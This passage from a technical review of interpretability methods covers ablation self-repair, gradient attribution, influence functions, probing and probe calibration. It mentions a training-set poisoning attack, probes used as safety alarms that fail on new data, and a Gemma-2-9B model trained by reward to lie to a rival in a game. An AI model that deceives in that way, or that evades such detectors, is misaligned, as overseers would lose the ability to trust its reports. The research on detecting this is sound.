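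There is good evidence of erasure in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other during ordinary runs in five of seven model families. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general is a fixed response rather than something the damage switches on. They had four models judge statements true or false, gradually weakened the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most, and measured what later components contributed. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution followed a straight line:

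contribution = constant + slope × strength of the signal

In 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, so the component helped more as the signal weakened. (They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalization. Changing one or two neurons probably disturbs the size of the residual stream much less than replacing a head.)

The straight line alone doesn't distinguish erasure from backup, because both columns of the table fit it with a slope of −0.7 and differ only in the constant. To tell them apart, we have to look at what the later component does in the intact model. The components Ahmad and colleagues feature from each model opposed the right verdict before any intervention, so they are examples of erasure. The name-moving heads of GPT-2 small look more like backup. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy "Mary"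 to the output. Eight known backup heads then raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

### Two attention scores that cover for each other

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. The head computes a score for each position in the text, a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the positions' *values*. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. (The third weight only rounds to zero, since a softmax never gives exactly zero.) Removing a score here means lowering it until its weight disappears:

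| Scores removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Everything after the head receives the same 1 in the first three rows, so no output score could tell them apart.

Gradients have the same blind spot. Write a_j for the score of position j, s_j for its weight, z for the model's output score, and g_j = ∂z/∂s_j for how strongly the output responds to that weight. The softmax derivative and the chain rule give

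∂z/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j)·g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_j·s_k·g_k

The weights sum to one, so 1 − s_j equals the sum of the other weights, and the expression simplifies to

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_{k≠j} s_k·(g_j − g_k)

A term is zero or close to it if position k has almost no weight, or if the output responds equally to positions j and k. When the values are the same at every position with a noticeable weight, this is true of all the terms. In the example, if z is the head's output, the g's are 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first weight is 1, but for the first score it is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0, because raising the score only moves weight between two equally useful positions.

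The gradient vanishes because gains and losses cancel, even though a softmax is most sensitive when its two weights are both 0.5. This differs from the saturation of a confident final softmax.

The paper found such cases in every input it tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on arbitrary thresholds for what counts as a noticeable weight and as agreement between the g's. More convincingly, removing the two largest scores together in these cases consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

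### A gradient that imitates joint removal

The paper's remedy, *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), leaves the model's forward run alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 before taking the softmax gradient.
- It treats the divisor in each normalization as a constant, so the gradient leaves out compensation by rescaling.
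- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

If the third position has a weight of 0.01 and the other two have 0.495 each, the ordinary gradient for the first score is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Raising the temperature to T = 2 changes the weights to 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the same formula gives 0.031. That is six times as much, or three times if we include the factor of 1/T from the derivative. The gradient recovers because the third position, whose value differs from the others, now has more weight.

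The halving corrects double counting. Suppose an input X = 3 produces a query 4X = 12 and a key 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but multiplying the gradient of 120 by the change of 3 gives an estimate of 360. Halving that estimate makes it exact in this case, but not for other replacements. If X becomes 1, the product falls by 160, but the halved estimate is 120.

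The paper proves that the attention gradient vanishes, and earlier work formally justifies the halving, but the raised temperature came from trial and error. The researchers looked for a change that approximated joint removal and gave faithful explanations, and they picked T = 2 from results for one model, Gemma-2 2B, on two text datasets. In the cases of self-repair they identified, the modified gradient tracked the effect of joint removal better than the ordinary gradient did.

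On the circuit benchmark from the previous section, GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients, and had the best score in ten of eleven combinations of model and task. (The trained method of Arora and colleagues has since scored far higher.) GIM and integrated gradients tied at 0.07 on CMD. The paper suggests that GIM may be better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, which CPR rewards. If so, its higher CPR is little evidence that it recovers components hidden by self-repair.

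The paper also tested GIM on input tokens and dropped each change in turn. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output falls when the top-ranked tokens go, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when the lowest-ranked ones go. These are averages over five models and six datasets:

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
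| Without the raised temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Of GIM's three changes, only the raised temperature is aimed at attention self-repair, and it makes the least difference. Most of the advantage on these tests comes from the other two, so GIM's success is only weak evidence that vanishing attention gradients were the main problem with earlier methods.

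### The firing squad

A removal that shows no effect can still be a correct result. The paper borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would be fatal. If we stop just one soldier from firing, whichever one it is, the prisoner still dies. That is a correct account of what happens when only one soldier holds fire, but it would be a mistake to conclude that neither soldier had anything to do with the death. Stopping both saves the prisoner, and a Shapley value would give each soldier half the responsibility, as it did for the two inputs in DeepLIFT's example.

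An engineer who wants to delete one attention head to save compute needs to know the effect of removing that head alone, including any self-repair. But the engineer can't use these single-removal results to delete every head that scored zero, because some of those heads may have compensated for each other when they were removed one at a time.

The joint effect is also not always the right one to estimate. In the attention example, it is relevant if an early component feeds the scores of both positions, because removing the component disturbs both. If the component feeds only one score, the relevant effect is that of disturbing that score alone. GIM assumes that every disturbance reaches all the interacting scores, an assumption its own paper calls naive.

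Removing parts together is the more direct test. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-moving heads and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head individually. Gong and colleagues used this idea to search for backup heads. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the main heads are gone. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

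To use this method, a researcher has to know which heads to remove first. Otherwise, they would have 10,296 pairs to test among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and testing pairs would still miss a group of three.

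## Does the training loss hide the documents behind a confident answer?

Leave-one-out attribution needs a new training run for every document, which would take far too much compute for a language model, so most methods use gradients to estimate the effect of deleting a document. These gradients usually come from the cross-entropy loss, which is nearly flat for any token the model already predicts confidently. A document can therefore appear to have had no effect even if the model learned a fact very well from it.

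### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how an output would change if a training document had slightly more or less weight. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize the total loss, so that the gradients of all the documents' losses add up to zero. If we increase the weight of document d by a small amount ε, the parameters have to move until the gradients balance again. To a first approximation,

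change in θ = −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

where H is the Hessian of the total loss. Deleting the document corresponds to ε = −1, so it raises the loss on a query q by about

influence of d on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

A large positive value means the document helped. For a language model, H would have billions of rows, and methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. The simplest, Grad-Dot, leaves H out and multiplies the two gradients.

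The formula contains two output scores, one for the query and one for the document. If the answer to the query is a single token, the model's confidence in it scales every document's influence by the same number, so it can't change their order. The model has a separate confidence in each token of a document.

### A hundredth of the weight

Write f for the log-odds of the correct token. As the earlier table of sensitivities showed, log p rises at a rate of 1 − p as f rises, so the cross-entropy loss L = −log p has a derivative of −(1 − p) with respect to f. The negative log-odds, −f, have a derivative of −1. The chain rule multiplies both by the same gradient of f with respect to the parameters, so

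∇L = (1 − p) · ∇(−f)

With cross-entropy, a token that the model predicts at 0.99 counts a hundredth as much as it would with log-odds.

Suppose a document contains an answer token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 and an irrelevant word that it predicts with a probability of 0.3. If we measure influence with log-odds, the answer's gradient contributes 10 to the document's influence on the query and the irrelevant word's contributes 1. With cross-entropy, they contribute 0.1 and 0.7, so the irrelevant word counts seven times as much as the answer.

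The shrinkage isn't necessarily a mistake. A model might have only one parameter, the log-odds of a fact stated by 50 identical documents, and a training penalty of 0.005 times the square of the log-odds. Training brings the log-odds to 6.63, a probability of 0.9987. Deleting one document lowers them by 0.018, and the influence function gives an estimate of 0.017. Deleting all 50 lowers them by 6.63, but the 50 estimates add up to only 0.87. As with the two soldiers, removing one document has almost no effect because the others remain.

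The small gradient accurately reflects the effect of deleting one document, but someone who wants to know where the model learned the fact is asking about the whole group. Dropping the factor 1 − p gives log-odds scores, which can rank documents but no longer estimate the effect of deleting one. In this example, each document scores 13, which is far from the effect of deleting it.

### Handwritten zeros among the airplanes

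Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, called this problem the *low-loss penalty*. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". These networks always called a new zero an airplane, while networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten digits almost at random, so the 150 images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four standard methods tested consistently ranked these images among the five most influential. The networks learned the zeros so easily that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude below the loss on the photographs.

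Rescaling every gradient to length one improved the rankings, in one case by a factor of 25. Methods that followed the loss throughout training also did better than those that used only the final network. Many tools nevertheless compute their gradients in a separate pass after training (Nautival, 2026, *Traceprop*), when the model is likely to be most confident.

### To log-odds and back

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, chose log-odds as their output score because log-odds respond more linearly than the loss to changes in the training set. Their method takes the gradient of each example's log-odds, compresses it with a random projection, and treats the network as a logistic regression on the compressed gradients φ. With Φ for the matrix of all these gradients, the score of example i is

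φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i · (1 − p_i)

The last factor comes from the standard formula for deleting one example from a logistic regression. It takes the score back towards cross-entropy.

The factor helped in their tests. They trained networks on random halves of a set of cat and dog photographs and measured how well TRAK predicted the order of the resulting outputs. Removing the factor lowered the rank correlation from 0.499 to 0.391. This is plausible for such a test because a random half rarely leaves out every photograph from which a network could learn the same thing, so an easy photograph really is replaceable.

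### A benchmark of invented facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that dropping the factor helps with tracing facts. In their *Controlled Attribution Benchmark*, a model learns invented facts that can only come from the fine-tuning documents. In one task, a made-up function returns the same made-up token for every number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in styles from tutorials to unit tests. The queries, such as "The output of f2(67) is", use phrasing that appears in none of these documents. A harder version adds decoys, which are one-line documents that copy this phrasing and end in the right answer token but describe a different function. In a second task, the model learns rules for sending objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to Birch.

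They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and compared eight gradient methods, including Grad-Dot, TRAK and EK-FAC, which approximates H layer by layer. They also tested BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and ignores the model. If N documents state a fact, *recall* is the share of them that a method puts in its top N. These are the results for 50 functions without decoys, where random ranking would give 0.02:

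| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repeating a fact across documents seems to hurt TRAK and EK-FAC, but the number of training steps was roughly fixed, so the models saw each document 200 times when it was the only one about its fact and four times when there were 50. The comparison therefore changes both the number of documents per fact and how often the models saw each one. Much of TRAK's collapse comes from compressing the gradients too far, as the version that compresses them less shows. Dropping the factor 1 − p barely helped either version of TRAK here, probably because the models were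 about equally confident on all the documents.

With decoys present, the 1 − p factor reduced TRAK's recall to zero. The models had memorized the real documents, so 1 − p averaged less than 0.01 for them, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the decoys. TRAK therefore gave each decoy roughly 20 times the weight of a real document, or more. Without the factor, average recall rose to 0.24 for the narrow version and 0.40 for the wide one.

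### The loss or the choice of tokens?

Yu and colleagues also calculated each document's score by averaging only its ten highest token scores, instead of the usual average over all tokens. For Grad-Dot on one model, with decoys and 50 documents per fact, recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with this token selection alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all the tasks, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

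That example suggests that the two changes matter about equally, but the averages over different numbers of documents are less tidy:

| Method and task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, sum instead of average | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot, functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Grad-Dot, with decoys | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
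| Grad-Dot, queues | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, functions | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, with decoys | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, queues | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without decoys, both methods solve the function task with log-odds alone. With decoys, most of the benefit of token selection seems to come from correcting for length. A decoy has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging divides the real document's evidence by a number 20 times larger. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them recovers most of the recall without token selection.

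Rescaling each document's gradient to length one, as Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed, is not enough here because it doesn't change the balance between tokens within a document. On the function task without decoys, this version of Grad-Dot averaged 0.08 with cross-entropy and 0.99 with log-odds.

### Deleting the documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of real facts from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million examples and picked 50 facts it had learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they deleted the 11,522 top-ranked examples, retrained the model with eight random seeds, and compared its accuracy with that of models retrained on all the data. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on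 other facts of the same kind, before and after the switch to log-odds.

| Method | Drop as published (points) | With log-odds | With log-odds and top ten tokens | Drop on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – | 4 → 12 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 | 11 → 15 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 | 3 → 8 |

Almost all the improvement comes from the loss. TRAK's fivefold gain is partly due to a weak starting point, because this test used one model, while Park and colleagues averaged over ten. With the factor in place, they reported a drop of 34 points on the same benchmark. The figures aren't directly comparable, because they deleted about 17,900 examples and measured the drop from 100%, whereas the later models lost about 14 points from retraining alone.

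Deleting every example that the benchmark lists as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the model must have relied heavily on other examples. Park and colleagues suggest that it may learn the pattern of an answer, so that a sentence calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" helps it call someone from Korea "Korean". This would also explain why deleting the top-ranked examples harms the model's recall of related facts.

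### Tokens that are easy for uninteresting reasons

A model can be confident in a token because it has learned a fact, or because the token closes a bracket or completes a familiar name. Log-odds restore the weight of both kinds of token. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and 1.41, so a comma that the model predicts with probability 0.9999 gets about as much weight as the answer. The comma still adds little to the influence if its gradient points in a different direction from the query's.

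In the function task, this was enough protection. With log-odds, answer tokens appeared among Grad-Dot's ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance, and no other type of token exceeded 1.4 times. But each function has its own answer token, so finding that token is almost enough to identify the right documents. In the queue task, every rule shares the answers "Cedar" and "Birch". Log-odds again highlighted the answers, but recall stayed much lower, perhaps because the answers don't show which rule a document teaches.

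Every target in FTRACE-TREX has the same formatting markers around the answer. The model predicts these markers almost perfectly, and Yu and colleagues removed them from the loss for all methods in the retraining test. This was sensible, but ordinary web text has no such list of tokens to remove.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) present the main evidence against log-odds in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They found that gradients of the ordinary loss worked best in models with up to eight billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They attribute TRAK's poor results largely to its use of log-odds gradients with one correction per example instead of one per token, and to its lack of normalization. With a correction for each token, log-odds gradients would be identical to loss gradients.

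The two results may differ because the models had learned their documents to different degrees. Chang and colleagues trained for two passes over the text, which probably left many facts uncertain enough for cross-entropy to register. The fine-tuned models trained for 4 to 200 passes. Even with the ordinary loss, Chang and colleagues found top-ranked documents that mostly matched the question's template, and they had to reduce the weight of gradient directions shared across questions.

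The benchmark of invented facts is also narrow. Its answers are single tokens, so the model's confidence in the query can't affect the ranking, though it could with longer answers. Each model learned only one task, and fine-tuning cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%. Token selection adds a setting, which users would have to choose without knowing which documents are right, and results on the queue task were best with more than ten tokens.

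BM25 had an average recall of at least 0.96 on all three tasks, so a user who only wants documents that state a fact may not need gradients. Word matching works well here because the function names and rule attributes are distinctive. More generally, it retrieves text with similar wording whether or not the facts agree, as *FASTTRACK* (2024) points out. It also doesn't identify which documents the model depended on. On FTRACE-TREX, BM25's selection contained 76% of the examples listed as stating the 50 facts, while TRAK's log-odds selection contained 24%. Yet deleting BM25's selection lowered accuracy by 15 points, compared with 40 points for TRAK's.

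## Do probes inherit flaws from the model's output?

An ordinary probe reads a model's *hidden states*, the activations that pass from one layer to the next, and never uses the model's output. Halving all the model's logits changes its confidence but not its hidden states, so a probe trained on those states gives the same results. The model's miscalibration therefore can't directly affect the probe, though the probe's own accuracy and confidence can still mislead. Several related methods that read hidden states or test a model's knowledge do use its output.

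### High scores on random labels

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech from hidden states with 97% accuracy. The model may have worked out the parts of speech, or the hidden states may only identify each word, and the probe may have learned from its training labels that "dog" is usually a noun. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags, which it can only do by memorizing them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 possible tags:

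| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes have almost identical accuracy on real tags, although they differ greatly in how well they memorize. Even when Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, the probe with 1,000 units reached 97.1%. These embeddings still identify the words, and a word's identity is enough to guess most tags. Accuracy is already so high that the trained layers have little room to improve it.

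Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer has slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe on that layer.

This also makes selectivity harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Its own probe, which prompts the model, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags. This made it appear to be the least selective, which contradicted the paper's other tests. Low selectivity can mean that the probe is too powerful or that the hidden states make words easy to identify.

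A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this control.

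### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In their *online code*, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next portion, up to 0.2% of the data. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger portions. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total length is

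L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in the next portion)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, K is the number of classes and p_i is the probability from the probe at step i. If the hidden states have a clear structure, the probe learns it from a few examples and the code is short. Memorizing words one by one takes more data, so the code is longer even if the final accuracy is just as high.

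| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

For the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 75% longer. Accuracy ranked the two sets of tags in the wrong order in eight of ten probe designs for this layer, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. A different code, whose length includes a description of the probe itself, gave similar results. It also removed unnecessary units from the probe, leaving 33 and 49 in the two hidden layers for real tags and 214 and 137 for random ones.

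ELMo's first layer does better on code length, but its second does better on selectivity. Code length depends on how easily a probe can learn the real tags. Selectivity depends on this too, but it is also lower when words are easy to identify from the layer.

Code length is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits, so it rises sharply when the probe gives a correct label a very low probability. A correct label adds 1 bit if its probability is 0.5, but about 10 bits if its probability is 0.001. A probe that becomes overconfident after training on a small portion of the data will therefore produce a longer code, even if the hidden states contain the same information.

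### Reading hidden states through the model's output layer

The *logit lens*, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, requires no training. It takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalization and output matrix. This gives a probability for every token, and researchers read these probabilities as the model's provisional prediction.

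The logit lens skips the later layers, which amounts to ablating them all by setting their contributions to zero. If those layers normally add 2 to the logit of "the" and nothing to the others, the lens understates the odds of "the" by a factor of 7.4 in every text (ignoring normalization). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over many texts and comparing these averages with the final output's. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of two other models, the lens's top prediction was often just the current input token.

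Their *tuned lens* transforms the hidden state h before applying the output layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A·h + b)

The vector b adds the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix A corrects for differences in how layers represent information. Each layer has its own A and b, trained to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's. These changes greatly reduced the bias and made the lens's predictions more accurate.

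The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, so it inherits the model's miscalibration. Belrose and colleagues had good reason to choose this target, since a lens trained on the correct next tokens might learn facts that the model doesn't use. The tuned lens and the logit lens also both end in a softmax, so their probabilities can saturate and hide what later layers add.

### Erasing a property and watching the predictions

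High probe accuracy shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic probing*, from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tests this by erasing the information:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove from the hidden states the directions that the probe uses.
3. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
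4. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and record how its predictions change.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word when the word was visible in the input and when it was masked.

| Property | Visible: intact | Visible: random removal | Visible: property removal | Masked: intact | Masked: random removal | Masked: property removal |
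|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entities | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Ends of phrases | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Grammatical relations | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy when the probed word was visible in BERT's input (always guessing the most common label would give 59%), but erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across all six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure.

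Amnesic probing is an ablation, so it can inherit flaws from the model's output. When the word was masked, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. When the word was visible, accuracy did not drop. This could be due to saturation, or the model may not need phrase boundaries to repeat a word it can see, in which case the result is correct. The two cases also differ in how many directions the procedure removed, 22 in one and 52 in the other. Recording the logit difference between the right word and the highest-scoring alternative would help to separate these explanations.

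In the last row, the procedure removed 820 directions for masked words, although BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions. Nothing was left after either kind of removal, so the identical results don't show whether BERT needs grammatical relations.

Later layers can also recover what the procedure erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers but left the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have recomputed the part of speech from other information, or used nonlinear traces that the linear probes missed. As with self-repair, a small change in the output would then understate how much the model relies on the property.

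### One answer, several wordings

Researchers also test what a language model knows by comparing the probabilities it gives to possible answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a problem with this method, using a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". Suppose the model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.50, "puddle" 0.03 and "whirlpool bath" 0.02. The model strongly favours the right idea, but "puddle" scores higher than "whirlpool bath" because "bathtub", which has most of the probability for that idea, isn't an option.

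One correction divides each answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt, such as "the answer is:", which raises the relative scores of rare wordings. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%.

It is less clear that competition between wordings caused the original errors. Holtzman and colleagues removed this competition by reversing questions about causes and effects, so that the options came first and the model scored the same ending each time. If competition were the main problem, raw probabilities should work better on the reversed questions. They did for only four of eight models, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed questions were phrased less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

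Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a limit on how much competition between wordings can matter. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, at most 0.10 is left for other wordings, so the first option would still win even if all of it belonged to the second. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers of instruction-tuned models. With that prompt, dividing by the generic probability usually reduced accuracy for models that benefit from seeing the options.

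That correction also does nothing for an explanation based on changes in log-probability. Write x for the question, x′ for the question with a word removed, y for the answer and g for the generic prompt. Then

log[P(y|x) / P(y|g)] − log[P(y|x′) / P(y|g)] = log P(y|x) − log P(y|x′)

A word can seem important when removing it only shifts probability between two wordings of the same answer. Suppose that removing a word shifts 0.18 of the probability from "bathtub" to "whirlpool bath". The log-probability of "whirlpool bath" rises by 2.3, so the word seems important, even though the total probability of the two wordings is still 0.52. Measuring the log-probability relative to that of "puddle" doesn't fix this. Adding up the probabilities of all wordings before comparing would, but the full list is rarely known.

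### Are probes better calibrated than the models they read?

Several recent studies trained probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct and compared them with the model's stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports errors of 0.015 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence, using Qwen3-14B on the TriviaQA dataset.

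The comparison favours the probe because it is trained on labels that mark which answers were correct, while stated confidence isn't adjusted using those labels. In the forecasting study, both were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with *AUROC* (the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a wrong one) of 0.756 and 0.758. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) made a fairer comparison by applying *Platt scaling* to all the confidence measures, which multiplies a score by one fitted number and adds another before converting it to a probability. Measures based on the model's output then became much more competitive in calibration error, although a linear probe still had the lowest mean squared error.

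A low calibration error can also be uninformative. On SimpleQA, a harder set of questions, Qwen3-14B was right only 6.6% of the time. The probe's error of 0.075 was far lower than the 0.661 for the model's stated confidence, but a probe that always output 0.066 would have an error of zero.

Probes, like the models they are applied to, can become overconfident as training keeps lowering their loss. If a probe has no constant term, doubling its weights raises a confidence of 0.9 to 0.988 without changing any classification. Penalizing large weights limits this but can't guarantee good calibration on other kinds of data.

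*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on questions and summaries. On a set of statements about animals, the probes had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 with a randomly initialized one, so they weren't merely memorizing words. On some of the new tasks, adding examples to the prompt improved the probes' ranking of true and false answers but worsened their calibration, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), by contrast, probes on models that grade other models' answers were underconfident on an easy dataset, where the models' stated confidence was often better calibrated.

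When a probe is used as an alarm, its threshold can fail on new data even if its ranking of examples is still partly accurate. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a simple probe for rule violations on kinds of data it had not seen. Its average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when they fitted it to each kind separately. With a threshold carried over from other domains, the false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. Resetting the threshold isn't always enough, because a new threshold can't correct a poor ranking. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on their original test of harmful requests but only 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched harmful and harmless ones.

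### When a truth probe predicts the answer instead

The model's output can also affect a probe through the choice of training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which the prompt contains a secret 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the secret and give a rival the opposite answer. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same in those conversations.

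One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward to play this game, lied to the rival in every test. A probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, but 0.994 for the answer the model was supposed to give. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth perfectly. Part of the improvement may come from having about twice as many training examples, and the new probe may only be reading a copy of the number in the prompt. Even so, the result shows that the first probe's low score was not evidence that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

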